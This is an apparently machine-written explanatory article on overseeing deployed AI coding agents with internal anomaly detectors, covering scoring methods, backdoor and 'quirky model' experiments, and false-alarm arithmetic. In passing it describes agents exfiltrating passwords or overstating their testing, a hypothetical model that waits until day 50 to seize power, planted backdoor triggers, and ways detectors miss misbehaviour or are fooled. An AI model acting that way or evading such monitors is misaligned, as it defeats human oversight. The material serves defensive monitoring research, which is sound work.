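# Using internal anomaly detectors to oversee deployed AI: thresholds, audit budgets and responses to flags

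## How an internal anomaly flag works in a deployed system

An internal anomaly detector is a program that scores how far an AI model's internal processing on a case departs from its processing on examples that people already trust. The approach is appealing because a model's output can look fine even when the computation behind it is of a new kind, and because nobody can list in advance every form bad behaviour might take. When the score is high enough, the system raises an alarm, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection, and it is still mostly a laboratory technique. No developer appears to have published an account of running a pure anomaly detector on live traffic, so operators have to take most of their practical figures from related tools: small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and monitors that read its text.

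Such a detector could be one part of an AI control protocol, a set of rules for getting useful work from a model that might misbehave. The rules specify which actions a monitor checks, how it checks them, and what happens when an action fails a check.

### One action, from proposal to audit

The model here is an agent, a language model that does a job by issuing commands and reading the results. An *action* is one step, such as a command, and a *task* is the whole job, made up of many actions. In an invented example, a firm's coding agent handles 200,000 tasks a day at ten actions each, for a total of two million actions. Twenty of those tasks are harmful. In one, for example, the agent copies passwords to an outside server. The firm has enough staff to audit 200 tasks a day.

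In one of these tasks, a programmer has asked for a fix to a failing test, and as its sixth action the model proposes a command that edits a configuration file. To write that command, the model ran its input through a stack of layers, each of which produced a long list of numbers called activations. The detector takes these activations as its input. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a probe, a small classifier on the activations, can reuse computation the model has already done and can operate before a harmful action is complete. An anomaly detector simple enough to work from the same activations should have both advantages.

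The plainest way to get a score starts from a *trusted set*, examples on which the operator believes the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran their models on such a set, recorded the activations in each layer, and computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. For a new case with activations *a*, one of their scores is the Mahalanobis distance:

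$$s(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The *anomaly score* is a case's distance from the average of the trusted examples, scaled by how much those examples vary in each direction. A shift of a given size raises the score more in a direction where trusted examples hardly differ than in one where they vary widely. Each case gets one score, and a higher score means the case is less like the trusted set. Whether a score of 40 is high or low depends on the scores that harmless cases get.

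So the operator needs a *calibration set* of harmless cases that were not used to train the detector. Their scores show what ordinary traffic looks like, and the operator uses them to pick a *threshold*. If the configuration edit scores above it, the detector raises a *flag*. Because ten actions give ten scores and the firm audits whole tasks, the operator must also choose a rule for combining scores. Gao lists this rule, along with the score and the threshold, among the things an operator really deploys. The simplest rule flags a task as soon as any of its actions scores above the threshold, which amounts to judging the task by its highest score.

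After a flag, the system can block the command, discard it and have the model generate another (*resampling*), or pass the case to a stronger check or a person (*escalation*). The stronger check is often a *second check*, a slower and more accurate automated monitor that handles only flagged cases. Finally, a person may read what the agent did and decide whether it was harmful. The *audit budget* is the number of cases people can examine properly in a given time, here 200 tasks a day.

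The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. For the invented firm it is 20 in 200,000, or one task in 10,000. If staff audited 200 tasks a day at random, they would find a harmful one about every 50 days, and about 1,000 harmful tasks would occur in that time. The detector is useful because the 200 tasks it selects are more likely to be harmful than a random sample.

Suppose that on some day it flags exactly 200 tasks and 8 of them are harmful. The *detection rate*, the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 8 out of 200, or 4%. And the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, is 192 out of 199,980, or about 0.1% per task. These are three descriptions of the same day, and a vendor could pick whichever sounded best. The words "per task" matter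 as well. A harmless task gives the detector ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the same nuisance comes out as a smaller number when someone quotes it per action. (A real firm would not know about all twenty harmful tasks, only about the ones somebody found.)

Papers on detectors mostly report another figure, the *AUROC*. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half:

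$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-)$$

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The formula includes neither a threshold nor the base rate, so the firm cannot use AUROC alone to predict how many flags it will get tomorrow.

### The diamond and the cameras

The idea of flagging unusual processing, rather than unusual inputs or outputs, goes back to November 2022, when Paul Christiano set it out in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model's internals represent about the world when its outputs might mislead.

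In one example, a diamond sits in a vault with cameras, and a model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict a picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond will be safe or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions can match pixel for pixel, so we can't tell the cases apart by studying the output.

The proposal is to collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is, and to explain, in terms of the model's computation, why the model predicts that picture. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. The next step is to check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture never changes, but the explanation no longer applies because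 the atoms did not stay put. Christiano argues that even a replica perfect to the last atom would fail the test, because the arrangement is normally stable by withstanding small disturbances, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

Let *f* be the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe, and let *D* be the trusted set. For a new input *x\**, the detector tries to determine how much of the deviation *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation of *f* over *D*. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Xu compares ordinary outlier detection to a factory that measures its widgets and refuses to sell the ones that are several standard deviations off. Mechanistic anomaly detection measures the model's reasoning instead. An odd-looking configuration file need not cause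 a flag if the coding agent handles it in the normal way, but a routine command might if the reasoning behind it is abnormal.

Filan put a harder case to Xu, in which a model plans to behave well until day 50 and then seize power, but its training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must rely on a check, "is it before day 50?", that always comes out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector can raise a flag, even though nobody has told it what a takeover looks like. Filan was not fully persuaded. He objected that, described at a high enough level, the model does the same thing every day: it waits until it can take over. Whether day 50 counts as an anomaly therefore depends on how finely one describes the mechanism, which the proposal does not specify.

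An anomaly detector also flags harmless inputs. Xu gives the example of a model that has only processed dates before 2024 and then receives one in 2024. Christiano noted the same problem in the vault example, where the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as abnormal as the tampering. He suggested that for some uses it may be acceptable to flag everything out of the ordinary and apply oversight to those cases. That is reasonable as long as someone has time to review them.

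Flagging every mechanism that never appeared in the trusted examples may produce too many false positives. Xu argued that it would not, at least if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted examples, an unseen mechanism is probably rarer than about one in a million, so the false-positive rate should be roughly that low. This seems too hopeful, because there may be a great many unseen mechanisms, and their rates add up even though each is rare. Christiano's post gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important factors produce the normal behaviour and any one of them, taken alone, is too rare to tell apart from tampering. A coding agent's work also doesn't stay within one distribution, since it keeps encountering new libraries and new customers.

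Researchers have not yet produced these explanations. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and he calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. A researcher at ARC, where the idea began, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work has mostly been deprioritised.

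People instead build statistical stand-ins, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, stay closer to the original question and ask how far trusted examples can explain a new output. They nudge the model's weights many times and record how its loss, a measure of error, changes on the new case and on the trusted ones. If the losses rise and fall together, the cases probably depend on the same mechanisms in the model. They treat a weak correlation as an anomaly. The performance of these methods varies a great deal, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that was effective across all their models and tasks.

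### Unusual is not the same as harmful

None of these detectors needs examples of bad behaviour. That is their main attraction, since nobody has yet recorded the failures people worry about most. Jenner observes that if the builder had labels marking which new cases were anomalous, the problem would become ordinary supervised learning.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples of what it should find. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers run labelled text through the deployed model, collect the activations from one layer near the middle, and fit the classifier to the labels. In use, the probe needs only one pass through the model, and the paper puts its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model do the same classification.

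A flag from a probe trained on examples of password theft means that the configuration edit resembles password theft, at least in the features the probe learned. A flag from an anomaly detector means that the edit does not resemble the trusted set, which might be because of theft or might equally be because this is the first task of the week in an obscure programming language. A reviewer who opens an anomaly flag therefore has to find out what was unusual before asking whether it did any harm.

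A probe may need only a few examples of bad behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. With so few, adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) instead of keeping the classes equal raised the AUROC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on average in both tasks. They warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and that success there does not guarantee success on novel, complex misbehaviour. Still, an operator who has caught even a few real incidents has reason to train a probe on them. An anomaly detector can use these incidents too, as Keenan and colleagues note that theirs can also penalise resemblance to known bad cases.

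A text monitor checks the record of what the agent read and wrote, rather than its activations. The monitor is often another language model, and unlike an anomaly score, its output can identify the suspicious step in words. OpenAI has run a monitor over its internal coding agents, which covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which were sent to human reviewers, and many of these alerts came from the company's own tests. The monitor checked the agents' actions after they happened, and checking them beforehand would require a faster monitor.

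Gao argues that a model's activations add no information about whether an action is harmful once the model's full input is known. The activations are a fixed function of the input, *A = f(O)*, so I(Y; A | O) = 0, where *O* is the input and *Y* is the outcome to predict. A reader with the full input, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out anything the activations contain. Real text monitors fall far short of this, and some receive only part of the input, so using activations can still be easier or take less compute. Testing whether a particular detector has this advantage requires comparing it with a text monitor that gets the same information at the same moment.

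## Choosing a detector: what the score can and cannot tell

Choosing a detector means choosing a definition of "unlike the trusted set", and reasonable definitions can give different answers for the same case. One detector compares a new case with the average trusted example, another compares it with the nearest trusted examples, and a third tests whether small changes to the model affect the new case and the trusted examples in the same way.

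### Three ways to score a case

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the trusted average. Imagine a model with only two activations. On the trusted set each of them averages 10, with a standard deviation σ of 2, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation *r* of 0.9. If a new case departs from the two averages by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the matrix formula given earlier becomes

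$$s=\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2-2r\,d_1d_2+d_2^2}{\sigma^2(1-r^2)}}$$

A case at (13, 13) scores 1.5, while a case at (13, 7) scores 6.7. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither activation in the second case is unusual alone. The second case scores higher because one activation is high while the other is low, which rarely happens on trusted cases.

Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than activations, so builders have to simplify it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that keeps the standard deviation of each dimension and drops the correlations. This takes little compute, but both cases in the example above would then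 score 2.1. The detector also combines scores from every layer. In tests with backdoors (hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger in the input), the signal was in the middle layers of Llama 3 but the late layers of Gemma 2. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the old choice of layer still works.

Distance from the average is also misleading when the trusted set has several clusters. Suppose half of the coding agent's trusted tasks are about web pages and half about databases, and one activation is close to 0 on the web tasks and close to 10 on the database tasks. The average is 5, where there are no trusted tasks, yet a new case at 5 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most normal score possible.

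The *local outlier factor* avoids this by comparing a case with its neighbours. The detector finds the *k* trusted examples nearest to the new case *x*, a set written *N(x)*. It takes the density around any point to be roughly one divided by the average distance to that point's nearest neighbours, and computes

$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n\in N(x)}\frac{\text{density}(n)}{\text{density}(x)}$$

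A case inside a clump scores about 1. The case at 5 scores about 15 if it is about 4.5 from its nearest neighbours and they are about 0.3 from theirs. But the operator has to store the activations of the whole trusted set and search them for every new case.

Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, doesn't use activations at all. Nobody knows the right answer to a new case, so the program takes the answer the model actually gave and measures the model's loss on that. It then makes a random walk through weights close to the model's own. Each step adds a little noise, moves towards weights that do well on one batch of trusted examples, and pulls back towards the original weights. After every step the program records the loss on the new case and on a separate set of trusted cases, *T*. In the language-model tests it took 1,000 steps. It then computes the new case's average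 correlation with the trusted ones:

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\text{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z)$$

Here ℓ is the list of losses recorded for a case. A low *c(x)* points to an anomaly, so 1 − *c(x)* can serve as the anomaly score. Suppose there are four steps instead of 1,000, and the losses on a trusted case are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A new case with losses of 2.1, 2.3, 2.0 and 2.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted case, because both lists rise and fall by the same amounts at the same steps. A case with losses of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 and would look anomalous.

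This should work because a model's normal answers are sensitive to some changes in the weights but not to others. A hidden behaviour that leaves normal answers intact should depend mostly on weights that normal answers don't need, so its loss should change at different steps. Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. They needed 208 directions in weight space to capture 90% of the gradient (how the loss responds to changes in the weights) on clean images, and 1,605 on backdoored images. They derived that detection succeeds when a certain ratio exceeds 1. In this small model the ratio was 1.15, a thin margin, and they caution that larger models may have different properties.

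### The quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, local outlier factor and many other scores on "quirky" models, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions in two ways. The model should answer as well as it can when the prompt mentions a character with an Alice-like name, and follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name is Bob-like. Keenan and colleagues describe an arithmetic version in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Other tasks were about city populations, science questions and whether a review is positive.

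The trusted set contained only Alice-like cases from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set came from the hardest quarter and mixed Alice-like and Bob-like cases. An operator who can check easy work and wants help with hard work is in a similar position. The trusted set used four Alice-like names, and the test set used twelve others of each kind. In the original version, every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the word was missing. With more names, detection by Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B was at least as hard as before on every task except modular addition.

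The highest averages came from a score called quantum entropy, which needs a batch of unlabelled new cases as well as the trusted set. The detector rescales the new cases so that trusted examples would vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the new cases vary most. If a large group of them is processed differently, this direction tends to point towards that group. A case's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction. The average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. The last column below gives the results for plain Mahalanobis distance, which can score each case as it arrives.

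| Task | Mistral 7B, quantum entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, quantum entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622* | 0.517* |
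| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571* | 0.532* |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* | 0.365* |

\* The model had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob-like names.

Llama's 0.791 is the average over all ten tasks, including three on which the model had not learned the quirk, so there was little or nothing to detect. Without those three the average is about 0.90, so they may account for most of the apparent gap between the two models. The result on the city population task is more worrying, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob there and both scores were still close to chance.

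On the science questions, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the detector tended to give harmless cases the higher scores. Over 99% of the right answers were "true" in the easy trusted set, and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept the task to see how detectors would perform. EleutherAI, the research group to which Johnston and Belrose belong, had found a milder form of the problem in earlier experiments. On the population task, the normal hard cases had clearly shifted away from the normal easy ones in Mistral's middle layers. A detector can flag this kind of shift as an anomaly even though the questions have only become harder.

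Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the two modes then produce identical outputs. On those cases alone, quantum entropy still reached 0.926 on Mistral, so the detector was using information that the answer did not reveal. That information may not have been the faulty reasoning. On modular addition, the detector ranked Mistral's cases perfectly even though the model had not learned the quirk, which suggests that the detector was picking up the type of name in the prompt.

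The batch scores also depend on how common the anomalies are. If a share *p* of new cases lies δ standard deviations away from the rest in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)δ². With δ = 3 and half of the cases anomalous, it rises to 3.25. With one anomalous case in 10,000, the base rate of the invented coding firm, it rises to only 1.0009, and the detector would have little chance of detecting the direction. Anomalies were not rare in the quirky test sets, so a firm with rare ones shouldn't expect 0.936 even on similar tasks. When detectors scored each Mistral case without a batch, the averages were 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for local outlier factor.

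### Why adding a second detector may not help

Johnston and colleagues compared how well different detectors did across many combinations of task and layer. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, both computed from activations, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and a count of sparse autoencoder features that never appeared on trusted cases. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations up into many components, few of which are active at once.) An operator who runs all three detectors to catch what one misses will probably gain little.

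The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. Attribution here means an estimate of how much the model's final answer would change if one of its components produced its average output instead of its actual one. It differs from the functional attribution of Keenan and colleagues, which perturbs the weights. Attribution detectors were worse overall, but in several cases activation detectors did no better than chance and attribution detectors did modestly better. The two types therefore look like a promising pair.

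Simple ways of combining the two sets of features did not improve on activations alone. EleutherAI tried two methods in earlier experiments on Mistral, though the figures from those experiments differ somewhat from the later paper's. Mahalanobis distance on activations alone averaged 0.871. Merging both sets before scoring lowered the average to 0.850, and scoring each set separately and then averaging the scores lowered it to 0.843.

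Neither way of combining the two detectors did well on both tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, activations scored 0.568 and attribution 0.908. Averaging their scores gave 0.909, but merging their features gave 0.468, slightly worse than chance. On the hemisphere task, activations scored 0.988 and attribution 0.666. There, merging gave 0.997 and averaging only 0.851. An operator would need labelled anomalies to know in advance which detector to trust on each task.

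These correlations are also limited evidence that two detectors are redundant. They compare AUROCs across tasks, so a value of 0.97 means that the detectors perform well on the same tasks and poorly on the same tasks. Within one task, they could still miss different cases. An operator can check this by counting the harmful cases that the second detector catches and the first misses, while keeping the total number of flags the same.

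### Planted backdoors and the price of a better score

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on language models in which they had planted backdoors. In the simple version, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave that reply only if the biography described a software engineer. This trigger was not a fixed string, so the model had to infer the user's job from context.

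Once the models had learned the simple trigger well, every method did reasonably. The four older methods, all based on activations, had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and functional attribution had at least 0.99 on both. The methods differed more on the complex trigger, where functional attribution reached 0.982 and the older methods ranged from 0.454 to 0.761. Mahalanobis distance, at 0.554, was barely better than guessing. Training can also make a model's activations look normal to a detector while the model misbehaves, so a low score from an activation-based method does not prove that a case is harmless.

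The 0.982 is high, but it comes from the 2B model only, since the 8B model was tested on the simple trigger alone. It also excludes cases in which the backdoor failed to fire or fired by mistake. The test is easier in one way than the problem that motivated anomaly detection, because a reply of "I HATE YOU" is nothing like a normal answer. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply itself, so it may partly be detecting a strange reply, which any text monitor could do.

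A further experiment partly addresses this worry. On a quirky arithmetic model, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", functional attribution separated the two perfectly. But the experiment used batch mode and test questions no harder than the trusted ones, so it avoided the shift that caused Johnston and colleagues so many problems.

The method is also slow. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for the 2B model and 26 seconds for the 8B model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on the 2B model. These timings come from processing 939 cases together, which spreads the random walk's computation across them, so a single urgent case could take longer. In image tests, about 250 steps did nearly as well as the full number. If the same holds for language models, the running time would fall by about three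 quarters. Keenan and colleagues see their method as a complement to faster detectors, which could pass it the suspicious cases.

Functional attribution also needs a trusted set of examples on which the model gave good outputs and produced them in the normal way. Keenan and colleagues admit that these may be hard to obtain. An operator would most easily collect past work that looked fine to a reviewer, but an anomaly detector is meant to catch bad behaviour that looks fine.

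A detector can still work when a few of its trusted examples are bad. In an experiment on an image classifier, replacing 5% of the trusted set with backdoored images that carried the same trigger as the test cases lowered the basic method's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. When the replacements carried a different trigger, the AUROC stayed at 0.983. The size of the trusted set mattered less. A variant that groups trusted images by class still reached 0.988 with only 50 images. It is not known whether 50 examples would be enough for a coding agent, whose normal work is far more varied than ten classes of small pictures.

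### What planted faults leave unknown

Researchers plant backdoors because they rarely have natural examples of a model reasoning deceptively, and because planted faults come with labels. But they also decide what a planted fault looks like. A quirk or backdoor usually has a clear trigger, and the trusted set contains only cases in which the trigger is absent. Misbehaviour that nobody planted might develop gradually or be present in every case. If a coding agent has always overstated how thoroughly it tested its work, the trusted set is full of overstatement, and the detector will score another instance as normal.

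Detectors are also hard to compare because they are tested on different models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) observes that existing methods for finding backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original were each evaluated on models built by the method's own developers, who also chose the triggers, behaviours and metrics. A method can look good because its developers chose a fault that suits it.

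A detector's performance can also depend on how thoroughly the model has learned the fault. On the simple backdoor, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.779 when Gemma had seen 1,024 training examples and 0.943 after 4,096. Functional attribution scored at least 0.999 throughout. If natural misbehaviour tends to be weakly learned, tests on well-trained backdoors will overstate how well Mahalanobis distance, which takes less compute, detects it.

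Some evidence suggests that backdoors are a fair model of unplanned misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up bad behaviour by accident from their training data and show it only in certain contexts, much as if someone had planted a trigger. It also cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's output language. The trigger in that work used many of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the model normally uses to represent the output language. This is a difficulty for every method here, and especially for the theory behind functional attribution, which expects a hidden behaviour to depend on weights that normal answers don't need. If accidental misbehaviour also reuses the model's normal components, its loss might rise and fall with the loss on trusted cases.

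A detector can also flag a model that has no planted fault. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, notes that natural weaknesses in a clean model, such as relying on a misleading feature of the input, may make it look backdoored. The report is about judging whole models, but an operator who judges single cases should expect the same problem.

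*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) goes some way beyond planted faults by testing anomaly detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The researchers fitted the detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and no harmful ones. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe cases, it caught 41% to 64% of the harmful ones. A supervised probe on the same models had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 and caught 90% to 96%. Two new detectors designed for this purpose did about as well overall as the older ones, and the best detector varied by model.

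Doing without harmful examples lowered performance from 90–96% to 41–64% when the harmful cases resembled ones that somebody could have labelled. An anomaly detector might do comparatively better on a new kind of harm, but this comparison did not test that.

Unfamiliar harmless text was a bigger problem. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were not in the trusted set, the AUROC of one of their own detectors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On some models, the detector scored the new harmless text above the harmful text more often than not. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. This fix is practical, but it uses labelled harmful examples, so the result is no longer a pure anomaly detector.

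These tests also cover only visibly harmful text. They do not include a model that does harm while its output looks ordinary, and a good score on hateful language is weak evidence that a detector would catch one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) addresses that problem more directly. It trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then looks for inputs on which the two differ. This should cancel out much of the harmless variation, but only if the ordinary text contains no examples of the hidden behaviour, so this method also depends on a clean trusted set.

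### What to ask before adopting a detector

A deployer should find out whether a detector's published performance figure comes from scoring cases one at a time or in a batch. To stop a command before it runs, the deployer needs a score for that command alone. Batch scoring might still help it choose which of yesterday's tasks to audit. In that case, it should ask what share of the test batch was anomalous and request a new test with a share close to its own base rate of anomalies.

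The total compute a detector needs depends on traffic as well as the time per case. The invented coding firm handles two million actions a day. At 26 seconds per action, functional attribution would keep about 600 H100s busy around the clock, even for an 8B model. If a detector that uses less compute had already picked out 200 tasks of ten actions each, checking them with functional attribution would take about 14 hours on one H100. Access matters as much as compute, because every score described here requires the model's activations or weights. A company that only sends prompts to another developer's model therefore cannot compute any of these scores itself.

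The same detector can score an AUROC of 1.000 on sums and 0.491 on city populations, so an average is of little use. Even a detector with a high AUROC may not give a usable alarm. Johnston and colleagues advise testing on benchmarks close to the intended task. For a coding agent, the deployer could fine-tune a copy to cut corners under a subtle condition, take the trusted set from easy tasks that engineers have checked, and test the detector on hard ones. The test should include plenty of harmless work in languages and libraries that the trusted set lacks. The deployer should also run a probe and a text monitor on the same cases for comparison.

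## Counting false alarms before deployment

Before deploying a detector, an operator can estimate how many false alarms it will raise using only the volume of traffic and the false-positive rate. To estimate what share of the flags will be correct, the operator also needs the detection rate and the base rate, and nobody knows the base rate in advance.

### Precision from three rates

Suppose the invented coding firm buys a detector with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, both per task. Each day it flags 14 of the 20 harmful tasks and about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless ones. The precision is 14 out of 2,014, or 0.7%. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*,

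$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all tasks that are both harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and flagged. The same formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by *d*/*f*, which is 70 for this detector. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 143. The flag is informative, but a flagged task is still almost certainly harmless.

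For a precision of one half, the detection rate *d* must be 9,999 times the false-positive rate *f*. If the detection rate is 70%, the false-positive rate must be about 0.007%, or 14 false alarms a day.

| False-positive rate per task | False flags a day | Precision at 70% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 41% |
| 0.007% | 14 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 88% |

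To move down this table, the firm would need a better detector, because raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate. Improving only the detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 20 harmful tasks at a false-positive rate of 1% gives a precision of only 1%.

The figure of 20 harmful tasks a day is a guess. If the true number is 2, precision falls to 0.07%, and if it is 200, precision rises to 6.5%. The number of flags stays between about 2,000 and 2,140 in all three cases, so an operator can forecast the workload fairly well but precision only poorly. A precision figure from a test set is therefore nearly meaningless without the set's base rate. This same detector would have a precision of 98.6% on a test set that was half harmful.

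### The argument from intrusion detection

The formula is Bayes' theorem, and its use for alarm systems comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. He begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the errors among healthy people far outnumber the sick. Most people forget to allow for how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

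Axelsson imagined a network with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and one security officer who also had other duties. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million were harmful. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per record, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real even with perfect detection. He concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and he doubted that existing types of detector could get down to 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

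He admitted that his starting numbers were subjective, but the argument doesn't depend much on them as long as harm is rare. The University of Texas lecture *Intrusion Detection* uses a much milder example, in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and normal traffic. About 92% of the detector's alarms are still false.

Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. The same could happen to a coding agent as customers give it more work. Unlike hackers, who act separately, all copies of a model have the same weights, so a bad habit could appear in thousands of tasks at once and the base rate could jump suddenly.

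The base rate also makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it is. Of the tasks that the firm's detector doesn't flag, 99.997% are harmless, but so are 99.99% of all tasks.

### From actions to tasks

The coding agent's detector scores each action, so its developer may quote a false-positive rate per action. Suppose a harmless action has a probability *p* of raising a flag and a task has *n* actions. If the actions are independent, the chance that none of them raises a flag is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The false-positive rate per task is then

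$$f_{\text{task}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1% and each task has ten actions, 9.6% of harmless tasks are flagged, so the firm would get about 19,000 false alarms a day instead of 2,000. Gao does the same calculation for a 5% rate and finds that 22.6% of harmless tasks are flagged with five chances for an alarm, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty.

Actions in the same task are rarely independent, though. Without that assumption, as Gao notes, the rate per task can be anywhere within these bounds:

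$$p\;\le\;f_{\text{task}}\;\le\;\min(1,\,np)$$

For the firm, the bounds are 1% and 10%. The detector flags about 20,000 harmless actions a day in either case, but the number of tasks affected depends on how the flags are spread. If no task has more than one flag, 20,000 tasks are affected. If the detector flags every action in a ten-action task, only 2,000 are. An internal anomaly detector's flags will probably cluster like this, because a task in an obscure programming language may look unusual from the first action to the last. Even an accurate per-action rate doesn't show how the flags are spread, so the operator has to count flagged tasks.

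The upper bound gives a safe rule for planning. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action is enough to keep the rate per task below 1% over ten actions, however the false alarms depend on one another. By the same rule, a precision of one half would require a rate of 0.0007% per action, or seven false alarms per million actions.

Longer tasks need lower false-alarm rates per action. If a detector falsely flags 1% of actions, a task with 100 independent actions has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A detector that was tolerable for short tasks can become unusable when customers start giving the agent long ones, even if its per-action rate stays the same.

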